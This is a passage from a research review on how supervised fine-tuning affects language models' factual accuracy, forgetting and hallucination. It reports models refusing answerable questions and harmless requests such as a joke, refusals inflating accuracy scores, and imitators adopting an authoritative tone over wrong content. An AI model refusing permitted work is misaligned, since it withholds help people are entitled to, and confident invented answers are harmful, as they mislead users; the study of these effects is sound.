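To tell these apart, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and kept everything else the same. The question was always which country a place is in. Some places had names made by recombining pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers assigned each place a real country at random, so its name gave no clue to the answer. They varied the number of places from a thousand to a million.

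The model learned every invented fact of both kinds and still answered at least 90% of the known training questions correctly. But the name-like places lowered its accuracy on the held-out facts by several points even in small numbers, and by 39 points at a million. The random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points, however many there were.

Limited capacity can't easily explain this, because a million identifiers should take up about as much room as a million made-up names. A general habit of answering can't easily explain it either, because both sets of examples required the model, equally often, to give answers it did not have. Changing the answers made little difference. When the researchers replaced the real countries with invented countries or random labels, a million name-like places still caused a drop of 38 to 41 points, and a million identifiers caused a drop of about 4.

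Real names and random strings differ in many ways, so Kaplan and colleagues also built two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely the base model's representation of each kind resembled its representations of real cities. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They then trained the model on 10,000 places of each kind:

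| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The more a kind of name resembled real cities before fine-tuning, the more the model forgot. Dang and colleagues had found that damage spreads through similar wording, but here the wording around the name was the same for every kind of name, so the difference had to come from the name.

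### How one name disturbs another

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as an associative memory, which pairs keys with answers. The key for Milan is the model's internal representation of the name, and the answer is Italy. Both are vectors, and all the pairs share the same parameters. If two keys overlap, changing what one retrieves also changes what the other retrieves.

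Suppose the model takes one training step on a new place whose answer is $a$. For an old place, the score of any candidate answer $y$ then changes by

$$\Delta s_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\; k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The vectors $u_y$ and $u_a$ represent the two answers, and $\bar{u}$ is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The first bracketed term measures how much the step favours $y$. The second measures how much the new place's key overlaps with the old one's.

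When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score for Greece therefore rises for Bergadena and, to a lesser extent, for Milan. If the two keys had no overlap, the second factor would be zero and Milan's scores would not change. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy when many such updates have raised the score for Greece, or some other wrong country, above the score for Italy.

Accuracy should fall more on facts for which the right answer was only slightly more likely than other answers, and it did. On held-out facts that the model had answered correctly only some of the time, accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%, a larger drop than on facts it had answered reliably.

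The theory does less well with the number of facts. It measures the total interference on an old fact by adding up the squared overlaps with all the new ones. A million identifiers with an average overlap of 0.45 give a total of at least 200,000, while ten thousand name-like places can't give more than 10,000, even if every overlap is perfect. The identifiers should therefore have done far more damage, but they caused a drop of at most about 4 points, while the 10,000 names caused a drop of 10. Kaplan and colleagues call the theory qualitative and claim only that it predicts which conditions cause more forgetting, but it gets that order wrong here. The most likely reason is that cosine similarity is a poor measure of the overlap that matters. For instance, the representations may all share a large part that does little lasting harm.

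The formula also treats the keys as fixed, but Kaplan and colleagues found that they move. In every condition, the representations of the held-out places shifted by about 5% during the first pass, as the model learned the format. The shift stayed at about 5% when the model learned identifiers but grew to about 11% when it learned name-like places. This supports interference in a broad sense, since the forgetting accompanied a larger shift in the model's representations, but the mechanism isn't quite the one in the formula.

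### Learning without forgetting

Distillation usually means training one model to match another model's probabilities. In self-distillation, the other model is an earlier copy of the one being trained. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model for one pass on known facts, froze a copy, and then trained the original on known and unknown facts together, penalizing it whenever its probabilities moved away from the copy's.

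Accuracy on the held-out facts then fell about 2 points from its peak, to 91%, compared with 78% after ordinary SFT. The model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary SFT. Methods that limited changes to the parameters, rather than to the model's output, left accuracy on the held-out facts between 80% and 83%.

Applying the penalty to the 76 most probable tokens at each position was enough, but applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect. Rival answers are usually among the most probable tokens, so this result fits the memory account, in which a fact is lost when a rival answer overtakes the right one.

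The other remedy is to train only part of the model. Each layer of a language model has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and earlier research had linked the feed-forward blocks to stored facts. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention blocks, the model kept 93.1% accuracy on the held-out facts and answered nearly 95% of the known training questions, but it learned only 1% of the unknown facts. When they updated only the feed-forward blocks, it learned 94% of the unknown facts and forgot as much as under ordinary SFT. Attention-only training therefore prevents forgetting by keeping the model from learning new facts, which is fine if the developers only want to teach a format.

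Whether it works on larger models is unclear. In an appendix on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, Kaplan and colleagues write that training a single component of the attention block was enough, but training the whole block was not. In their figures for the small model, training the whole block worked as well as training any single component.

They also tried both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and responses in which facts turn up only incidentally. They measured response quality by how often a larger model preferred the responses to reference answers:

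| Training | Known facts right at the end | Change from the start | Responses preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | | 38.8% |
| Ordinary SFT | 79.5% | −2.6 points | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | +3.1 points | 52.3% |
| Attention only | 86.0% | +4.3 points | 47.2% |

Kaplan and colleagues emphasise the drop from the highest accuracy in any run, 86.9%. By that measure, ordinary SFT lost 7.4 points, self-distillation 1.7 and attention-only training 0.9. But ordinary SFT reached that 86.9% after its third pass, and stopping there would have kept more facts than either remedy did, though possibly with worse responses, since the researchers chose the fourth pass for quality. The test also had only 229 questions, so the 2.6 points that ordinary SFT lost from its starting level amount to about six answers. The remedies probably help on realistic data, but these results are much weaker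 evidence than the controlled experiment.

### Does this rule out copying?

The experiment with invented places is evidence against the broad version of behaviour cloning, in which the model ignores even facts it knows. Gekhman and colleagues' results seemed to require that version, but Schulman's prediction was about questions the model can't answer.

Kaplan and colleagues did not test that prediction. They were measuring forgetting, so their main test contains only facts the model knew well. The appendices add facts it knew partly or faintly, but no held-out questions whose answers it didn't know at all. A model that had learned a million identifiers might still place Milan in Italy but confidently name a country for every real village it had never heard of, and it would look almost undamaged in this study.

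The scoring would have hidden the habit in any case, because a guess and an admission of ignorance both count as wrong. Detecting it would require asking the model about places it doesn't know, before and after training, and counting how often it declines to answer. Becker and colleagues counted refusals on unanswerable questions in a study that also varied the share of known claims in the training responses.

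Fine-tuning affected faintly known facts ("weakly known" in Gekhman's scheme) differently from well-known ones, which is a reason not to assume that the rest would follow the same pattern. Before fine-tuning, the model got about 15% to 17% of the weakly known facts right. Training with unknown facts left this at about 14%, while training on known facts alone cut it to 4% or 5%. On well-known facts, training on known facts alone gave the higher accuracy. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easy facts may suppress the more laborious recall that faint ones need.

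The identifiers also pose a problem, because a string like "Loc_fcfb46ee" looks like nothing in an ordinary geography question, and the model could easily learn to treat such strings differently. It might learn to answer with some country whenever it sees one, without changing how it handles real names. Bergadena looks like a real town's name, so the same habit would spread to real towns. Behaviour cloning would then predict much forgetting from name-like places and little from identifiers, as interference does.

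The graded test doesn't settle whether the cause is copying or interference, because a name with more identifier tokens both overlaps less with real cities and looks odder. The success of self-distillation doesn't settle it either, because the penalty keeps the model's answers close to what they were, which would limit a spreading habit as well as interference.

Some indirect evidence suggests that such habits can stay confined to the type of question they were trained on. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), researchers trained models to refuse questions that had led to one type of made-up answer. The models refused only 28% of the questions that led to another type. A habit of answering might also carry over poorly. But refusing and answering may not spread in the same way, and the two types of made-up answer differed in more than how the names looked.

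A confined habit of guessing would have to form early in training, because guessing lowers the loss mostly before the model has learned the individual facts. It would then have to persist until the end of training, when the model had learned every invented place and no longer needed to guess. It would also have to be strong enough to override "Italy" for Milan, and to get stronger with every tenfold increase in the number of places. Interference explains all this more simply and is the better explanation for facts the model already knew, but the study leaves open how much models learn to guess about everything else.

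The remedies have the same gap. Self-distillation preserves facts, but a model that keeps its old facts may still guess when it has none. Kim, Luo and colleagues, in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that it can make models express uncertainty less often while working through mathematics and get worse results. They trace this to teachers that had been given a lot of extra information. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use roughly this kind of teacher, a copy of the model that is shown an expert's demonstration. Kaplan and colleagues' method may avoid the problem because its frozen copy gets no extra information, but they didn't measure expressions of uncertainty.

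### Lost facts or lost access?

Later researchers have questioned whether the forgotten facts are gone. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned three models on multiple-choice medical questions. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 65% of a set of general trivia questions correctly before fine-tuning and 44% afterwards. But when given a choice of answers to the same kind of questions, it did about as well as before. The researchers then examined 300 questions that it had got right before fine-tuning and wrong afterwards. In 77% of these cases, the problem was a long-winded or wrongly formatted answer. Putting four examples in the prompt recovered 90% of them.

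This probably explains little of the forgetting in the experiment with invented places, where the training and test questions had the same short format. It could explain more of the loss on Alpaca, where the model was trained to write full responses and then tested on short factual questions.

Chen and colleagues also tried a version of self-distillation, using passages from Wikipedia to keep the model close to its original version. On Llama it recovered about a third of the lost trivia accuracy, but on one of the other two models it recovered almost nothing. This suggests that the remedy won't always work as well as it did on short factual questions, though it isn't a failed replication, because their training data and measure were different.

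Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer a different associative-memory account. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, another small open model, on documents about invented people with randomly chosen employers, cities and languages. The model's recall of old facts collapsed when it had learned almost none of the new ones. Recall then partly recovered, although the model never saw the old facts again, and finally began to decline slowly.

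They attribute the collapse to what the new facts have in common. Early in training, making their shared kind of answer more probable is the quickest way to reduce the loss on all of them. This also shifts the representations of old facts in the same direction, so the new answers outrank the right ones. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift no longer reduces the loss, and the normalisation layers, which keep the size of the model's internal vectors constant, cause training to reverse it.

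To test this, Palit and colleagues removed the strongest direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the hidden facts, whereas removing a random direction had no effect. They also trained the model on real products whose manufacturers it didn't know. In that case the old facts never recovered on their own, perhaps because the kind of product gives a clue to the manufacturer, so the shared push stayed useful. Removing the strongest direction again restored most of them.

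The two accounts partly agree. In Palit and colleagues' smaller models, old facts with the same kind of answer as the new facts eroded steadily rather than collapsing, as they drifted towards the answers of new facts with overlapping keys. Kaplan and colleagues describe much the same process, and the places they invented were in the same countries as real ones.

The early collapse, though, looks rather like the habit that Schulman's argument requires. Before the model has learned which answer goes with which name, it becomes more likely to give the sort of answer its examples contain, even to questions about other things. If this is a form of copying, it can disappear with further training, so a study mainly of the finished model could easily miss it.

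## Changing the demonstrations to fit what the model knows

Kaplan and colleagues' main test left out questions their model couldn't answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) included such questions in their tests in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, and also varied how the demonstrator had responded to similar questions in training.

### What a model falls back on

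Suppose that some of the training questions are about things the base model knows nothing about. The model learns those answers slowly, one at a time, but it can lower its loss sooner by giving the same guess to all of them. The best guess of this kind is

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

Here $P$ is a single set of probabilities that the model uses for every question, $s_i$ is the training signal for example $i$ (in SFT, the demonstrator's response), and $L$ is the loss. In SFT, the best guess gives each response a probability equal to its share of the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that the model falls back on this guess when it is later given an unfamiliar question.

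They tested this first with Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, and MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. In one training set, the answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, this was true only of the familiar questions, and the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. On those unfamiliar questions, a model that splits its guess evenly between B and C has an average loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, while one that guesses evenly among all four letters averages $\ln 4$, about 1.39.

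Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards an even spread across the letters and the second towards half B and half C. When the second model didn't know the answer, it copied its demonstrator's pattern of answers.

The other experiment used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. Kang and colleagues drew 12 answers to each question from the base model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then compared three ways of labelling the training questions:

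| Training labels | Response to unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| Correct answer to every question | Increasingly wrong answers |
| Correct answer if familiar, "I don't know" if not | Increasingly "I don't know" |
| As many "I don't know" labels, placed at random | A mixture that did not depend on familiarity |

The random labels serve as a control. The last two models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose refusals were on questions it couldn't answer learned when to refuse. So the base model must contain some usable signal of whether a question is familiar, even though the SFT loss ignores it. The experiments gave similar results with Mistral 7B, another open model.

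This is a more direct test of behaviour cloning than the loss of old facts, which interference can also cause. If all 12 of the base model's answers to a question were wrong, it probably had no stored answer for interference to damage. Interference also doesn't explain why a model would decline to answer in one case and invent an answer in the other, when the main difference was how the demonstrator had handled unfamiliar questions.

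Kang and colleagues identified the unfamiliar questions by the base model's wrong answers, so their experiment does not show that fine-tuning created the guessing. The model kept guessing after training on correct answers, but refused instead after training on well-placed refusals. Schulman's argument depends only on the weaker claim that demonstrations influence whether a model answers without knowledge, and the evidence for that is good on short questions.

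The definition of "unfamiliar" was also rather broad. A TriviaQA question could count as unfamiliar even if the base model had answered it correctly five times out of 12. On MMLU, the cut-off corresponds to a probability of about 70% for the right letter. Changing the answer to every unfamiliar question to "I don't know" would teach a model to withhold some answers it could often get right.

### Fitting longer answers to the model

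The model may know the botanist's nationality and field but not her birthplace, so "I don't know" is a poor replacement for a four-paragraph biography. Kang and colleagues use a question about Edith Wilson, Woodrow Wilson's wife, to illustrate how demonstrations that better fit the model's knowledge might help. A model trained on detailed answers that contain unfamiliar facts describes her as Lyndon Johnson's wife and a former seamstress from Philadelphia. When trained on answers without such details, it writes only that she was a former first lady.

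One way to get demonstrations like that is to let the base model write them. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, arrived at this idea through a pilot study with Llama 2 7B. They had the base model write one set of training biographies with relevant documents to consult and another from memory. About 55% of its claims were correct with documents, compared with 39% without. But the model fine-tuned on the biographies written with documents did slightly worse, with 35.7% of its claims correct, compared with 37.9% for the model fine-tuned on those written from memory. Both models stated about 13 correct facts per person, but the first made 23.7 errors and the second 21.8. The difference is small for a test on 183 people, though it is in the direction Schulman would have predicted.

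FLAME, which Lin and colleagues built on this result, first sorts the training instructions by whether they call for facts. It keeps the human response to a request for, say, a story about a pig who goes to the moon. When a request calls for facts, it replaces the human response with ten that the base model generates from memory, prompted with five similar requests and their human answers.

On Llama 2 70B, this raised the share of correct claims in biographies from 44.7% to 49.5%. The biographies contained slightly fewer correct facts per person (19.9 instead of 21.1) and many fewer wrong ones (19.5 instead of 26.8), and the model followed instructions about as well as before. But on another set of factual requests, the share of correct claims stayed at about 54%. The base model scored 53.1% on biographies when prompted with a few examples, so FLAME recovered only about half of the accuracy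 lost through ordinary SFT.

A weakness of this method is that a base model also makes things up. If someone trains the model on a birthplace it invented, the demonstration contains the guessing that the method was meant to prevent.

UNIT, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025, shortens the human response. According to Becker and colleagues, the version they tested splits the response into separate claims, estimates the probability the model assigns to each claim in its context, and cuts the improbable ones. This takes little compute, but the probability depends on the claim's wording and position as well as on the model's knowledge.

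Becker and colleagues' own method, Recall Rewrite, tests the model's memory by questioning it. A stronger model (GPT-5 mini) splits the human response into claims and picks out those that depend on knowledge. It writes five questions about each of these claims, and the base model answers each question twice. The stronger model then judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. The claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. Finally, the stronger model rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

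Requiring support from two questions guards against a question that gives the answer away, and tolerating two contradicted questions allows for vague questions with several good answers.

### A claim about dark matter

One of the training prompts asks what dark matter is. The human response calls it a hypothetical form of matter that doesn't interact with the electromagnetic field, then adds that it is thought to make up about 85% of the matter in the known universe.

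To check the figure, GPT-5 mini wrote questions such as what percentage of the universe's matter is believed to be dark matter. The base model, Qwen 3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba, answered 27% all ten times. That is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy, so the model had stored a real figure but attached it to the wrong quantity. The claim counted as unknown because no answers supported it and the answers to five questions contradicted it. At least eight of the ten answers supported each of the response's other knowledge-dependent claims. The rewritten demonstration therefore keeps the first sentence and drops the second.

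The method removed a true statement, as intended, because it compares the response with the model's memory rather than with the facts. The same rule would keep a writer's false statement if the model's memory contained the same mistake. Dropping the 85% also doesn't correct the 27%. It only stops training the model to state a figure that conflicts with what it has stored.

Recall Rewrite sometimes misjudges what the model knows. One human response said that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. The base model gave the right year in nine of ten answers, but every question also asked for the city, and three answers named a different city. The claim therefore failed, although a separate claim that Warsaw was the capital in 1640 passed.

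Becker and colleagues applied Recall Rewrite to 3,467 English prompts and responses from Open Assistant, a collection written by volunteers. These contained about 64,000 claims, of which about 40,000 depended on knowledge. The method removed about 8,200 of those, roughly a fifth, and turned 302 responses into refusals.

Some of the refusals were plain mistakes. One person asked whether they could have eaten pizza, given that all pizza is food and they had eaten no food that day. The human demonstrator correctly answered no. Recall Rewrite removed none of the claims in that answer but still replaced it with "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

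### Refusing half the biographies

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on each version of the training data and asked for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. GPT-4 split the biographies into claims, and a smaller model checked each claim against the person's page. Claims that the page neither confirmed nor contradicted didn't count.

| Training responses | People refused | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
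|---|---|---|---|
| Original human responses (ordinary SFT) | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

FLAME did no better than ordinary SFT here, unlike in Lin and colleagues' experiment with the 70B model. A 4B model has stored less about obscure people, so its own responses probably contain more made-up claims. Consistent with this, Becker and colleagues got 42.3% when they started from the base model's responses but removed claims that Wikipedia didn't support. They also had the model expand its first draft, but without that step the figure was still 37.8%. The two studies used different base models and fact-checkers, so size may not fully explain the difference. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) trims training responses to what Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters can get right. In a related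 comparison in that paper, training on the best of five responses generated by prompting with examples gave slightly less accurate statements than training on the original responses.

Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims, but it refused to answer for half the people and stated half as many supported claims as ordinary SFT. These drawbacks are hard to see in some of the published scores. On FActScore, a common measure of accuracy in long answers, Recall Rewrite scored 76.4 and ordinary SFT scored 34.1. But Becker and colleagues used a version that counts a refusal as fully correct, so a model that refused every time would score 100. Recall Rewrite's 252 refusals alone contribute 50.4 of its 76.4 points.

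The second test, WildHalu, asks about 500 people, places, products and other subjects that users had brought up. About half of them have no Wikipedia page. The model trained with Recall Rewrite refused 55 times, and the one trained with ordinary SFT refused twice. With Recall Rewrite, the share of claims that were supported rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, but the number of supported claims fell from 8,059 to 6,157.

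### More accurate or more cautious?

A model can raise its share of supported claims without improving any of its biographies, just by refusing to write about the people it knows least. Becker and colleagues' comparison of individual prompts lets readers work out how much of the gain came from such refusals.

Both models wrote biographies of the same 248 people. For these people, ordinary SFT averaged 14.7 true claims and 15.6 false ones, so about 49% of its claims were true, compared with 36% for everyone. Leaving out the people whom Recall Rewrite refused to write about would therefore have raised ordinary SFT's share by about 12.5 points without changing the remaining biographies. Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true claims and 8.0 false ones for the same 248 people, or 56% true, which accounts for the other 8 points. About three-fifths of the overall gain on biographies thus comes from choosing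 whom to write about. On WildHalu, where Recall Rewrite refused much less, about a third of the gain comes from refusals by the same calculation.

The improvement on the same 248 people was also a form of caution, since the biographies became shorter and contained fewer true claims. But the model was selective, leaving out 1.7 false claims for every true one.

Most of the refusals were for people whom ordinary SFT described inaccurately. Ordinary SFT had written about 248 of the 252 people Recall Rewrite refused to write about, and for 224 of those 248, fewer than 40% of its claims were true. One was Maja Jager, a Danish archer. Ordinary SFT described her as a Swedish singer who had won a television talent show and come tenth in Eurovision, and only one of its 22 claims was true. Recall Rewrite replied that it had insufficient information. But it gave the same reply about Lovenox, a drug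 that prevents blood clots, although all 21 of ordinary SFT's claims about it were correct.

In a few cases, Recall Rewrite gave a better answer, not just a shorter one. Ordinary SFT described Monocle3 as a brain implant for Parkinson's disease, while Recall Rewrite correctly described it as software for analysing gene activity in single cells. Sometimes it did worse than ordinary SFT. For example, it falsely described the Pokémon Glaceon as having wings, and it made more false claims in that answer than ordinary SFT did.

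A benchmark called UnknownBench provides another way to separate judgement from caution. It mixes ordinary questions with an equal number that have no answer, for instance because they mention something that doesn't exist. Becker and colleagues report what share of the unanswerable questions each model refused and what share of its refusals were right. The rate of mistaken refusals follows from those two figures:

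| Type of question | Training | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused | Handled correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | Ordinary SFT | 57% | 12% | 73% |
| | Recall Rewrite | 64% | 23% | 71% |
| Invented concepts | Ordinary SFT | 44% | 12% | 66% |
| | Recall Rewrite | 66% | 27% | 70% |
| Real questions with invented words | Ordinary SFT | 51% | 24% | 63% |
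| | Recall Rewrite | 79% | 47% | 66% |

With Recall Rewrite, the model refused more of the unanswerable questions, but it also refused roughly twice as many answerable ones. The share of questions it handled correctly rose by three or four percentage points on two question types and fell by two on the third. This suggests that the model became much more likely to refuse but only slightly better, if at all, at identifying which questions to refuse. The change may still be worthwhile where a false answer does more harm than a missing one.

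The model also began refusing some requests that needed no facts. On a test of instruction-following, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, including one for a short joke about a man who works at the tax office. The rewriting had removed some of the demonstrator's knowledge that the model lacked, but it had also added mistaken refusals to the training data. The model copied these refusals, which included one in reply to "Tell me a funny joke!"

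The model's refusal rate depended heavily on the number of refusals in its training data. When Becker and colleagues kept the same rewritten answers but included 100 refusals instead of 302, the model refused requests about 66 people instead of 252. The share of supported claims in the biographies fell to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT's. On WildHalu it stayed at 82.8%, above UNIT's 81.2%, so removing unknown claims seems to help even when the model refuses less.

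A stricter rule for what counts as known supports the same conclusion, but only on biographies. The rule requires support from three questions, and both answers to each must agree with the claim. With 100 refusals in training, it raised the share of supported claims from 43.9% to 49.8%. The model refused to write about almost the same number of people and stated slightly more supported claims. On WildHalu, the stricter rule brought no improvement.

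### Training on known and unknown claims

The methods in these comparisons differ in many ways besides how well their training responses match the model's knowledge, so Becker and colleagues ran a more controlled test on Qwen 3 4B. They built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The base model knew all the knowledge-dependent claims in the answers of one set, half of those in another, and none of those in the third.

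| Known claims in training answers | Claims per training answer | People refused | Supported claims in biographies | Share supported, biographies | Share supported, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

The share of supported claims was higher only when every claim was known. Going from no known claims to half made no real difference on either test. If each unknown claim did a little harm, the model trained on the half-known set should have scored between the other two.

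The refusals suggest a reason. All three models saw the same 302 refusals in training, but on biographies one refused to write about 214 people and the others refused almost nobody. When every training answer contains only claims the model knows, refusals coincide with gaps in its knowledge. When many answers contain claims it doesn't know, the model sees far more cases in which the demonstrator answers anyway, so ignorance is no longer a good sign that it should refuse. Kang and colleagues' random labels had broken the same link, and their model also failed to refuse selectively. This explanation fits the biographies well, though on WildHalu the number of refusals rose more gradually, from 22 to 45 to 97.

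Becker and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't keep the number of claims per answer equal. Unknown claims were rarer, so the training answers with no known claims were shorter. The effect of the training doesn't seem to come simply from a change in how much the models wrote, since the table implies that the model trained only on known claims made about 18 checkable claims per biography and the one trained on no known claims made about 19. But unknown claims are likely to be more specific than known ones, with more dates and figures, so the three training sets may have taught the models different styles as well as different relationships between what they write and what they know.

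The test also can't show how much accuracy improved for the same people, because the model with the best share refused so many of them. In the earlier comparison, leaving out a similar number of people raised ordinary SFT's share by about as much as the difference here. So the test is good evidence that fitting the demonstrations to the model's knowledge changes when the model refuses, but weaker evidence that it makes the remaining claims more accurate. The test also covers only one small model and one data set.

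### What later training changes

Developers often follow SFT with preference training, which makes a model more likely to produce the better of two responses. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on such pairs. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, which trains the model on scores for its own responses. When a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code, they call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

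The developers of OLMo 3, an open model, have published a copy of it after each stage. Becker and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter copies the same two tests, along with two models that they had trained from the same base on the Open Assistant data:

| OLMo 3 7B | People refused | Supported claims in biographies | Share supported, biographies | Share supported, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
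| Official, after SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% | 77.9% |
| Official, after DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% | 76.6% |
| Official, after reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% | 78.5% |
| Ordinary SFT on Open Assistant | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% | 77.9% |
| Recall Rewrite on Open Assistant | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% | 82.7% |

The official model learned to refuse mainly during DPO and, unlike Recall Rewrite, did so without losing coverage. It stated about 9 supported claims per person it wrote about after SFT and about 17 after DPO, so it stated more supported claims in total even though it refused 200 people. Part of the increase per person comes from refusing the people it knew least about. On WildHalu, where refusals stayed rare, the share of supported claims hardly changed, and Recall Rewrite did better than any of the official copies.

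DPO alone doesn't make models more accurate. When Lin and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B ordinary preference training, which rewarded following instructions, its biographies became longer. Correct facts per person rose from 21.1 to 24.6, but errors rose from 26.8 to 35.0. When they started from FLAME and added preference pairs chosen for accuracy, the model produced 25.9 correct facts and 28.5 errors per person.

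Preference training can also repeat the original mismatch between demonstrator and model. In a pilot study, Lin and colleagues used biographies written with documents as the better response in each pair and biographies written from memory as the worse one. The share of correct claims fell from 35.7% after SFT alone to 23.5%. The model had learned to imitate the better-informed biographies without access to the documents used to write them.

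In reinforcement learning, what a model falls back on when a question is unfamiliar depends on how its responses are scored. Kang and colleagues trained two models, giving each 2 points for a right answer and taking away 3 for a wrong one. The first model also lost 3 points for declining to answer. A blind guess among four options scores $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$ on average, so guessing was better than declining. For the second model, declining scored 0, so an answer was worth giving only if it had more than a 60% chance of being right. On unfamiliar questions, the first model increasingly guessed and the second increasingly declined.

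Checking every claim in long answers during training takes a lot of resources, so Kang and colleagues used a reward model, a separate language model that predicts the score. The reward model can also lack the knowledge to judge a claim. One reward model learned from responses by GPT-3.5, which included true claims that it could not verify, and it came to overrate unfamiliar claims. Another learned from responses by its own base model, whose unfamiliar claims were mostly false, and it came to give such claims low scores. Training with the second reward model produced at least as many true facts as ordinary SFT and considerably fewer false ones. For example, the model trained this way described the film *The Whales of August* only as being about two elderly sisters who live together in Maine. The model trained with ordinary SFT added names and a setting, some of which were wrong.

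Alibaba's finished version of Qwen 3 4B refused to write about 243 of the 500 people in Becker and colleagues' biography test, nearly as many as the model trained with Recall Rewrite. But it made 6,100 supported claims about the rest, more than twice as many as the Recall Rewrite model, and 60.5% of its claims were supported. Alibaba used far more data and several stages of training, so the comparison can't show whether the data or the stages caused the difference. Becker and colleagues also haven't tested whether a model that starts from Recall Rewrite would keep its advantage through those later stages.

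## Style, confidence and identity copied from stronger models

Lin and colleagues fitted the demonstrations to what the model had already learned. Many developers instead fine-tune a model (the student) on answers from a stronger one (the teacher), which has almost certainly learned more. The teacher's answers contain facts, but they also have a layout, a tone and sometimes traces of the teacher that no reader would notice.

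### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and announced that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers claimed that their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023, preprint) tested such claims.

For "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs", researchers collected ChatGPT's answers from public sources, including about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research data set and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, on up to 150 million tokens of this text.

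The first results looked very good. About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal or better. Ratings from GPT-4 followed much the same pattern. But the students did poorly on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
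|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Short factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on 6,000 short questions and answers raised the scores, but training on a much larger set of general conversations lowered them.

The drop may overstate how much knowledge the students lost. The test accepts only an exact match, and a student that has learned to chat may give the right name within a paragraph, as Chen and colleagues' medical models often did. Some of the rise may also come from practice at giving short answers. But training on conversations didn't improve the students' results on exam questions or programming tasks either, so there is little sign that they gained ChatGPT's knowledge.

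They had clearly gained its manner. Gudibande and colleagues compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts:

| Feature of the answers | Before training | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a list when ChatGPT's does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Contains a summary paragraph when ChatGPT's does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
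| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The last column compares two of ChatGPT's own answers, so it is roughly the best score a student model could get. All these features were visible in the training text. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the best student model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but the content was wrong throughout. The crowd workers were not experts and could easily have missed errors like these.

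Copying the teacher's manner can also be useful. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid toxic replies, and the students became less toxic as they imitated it.

### Padded answers and borrowed phrases

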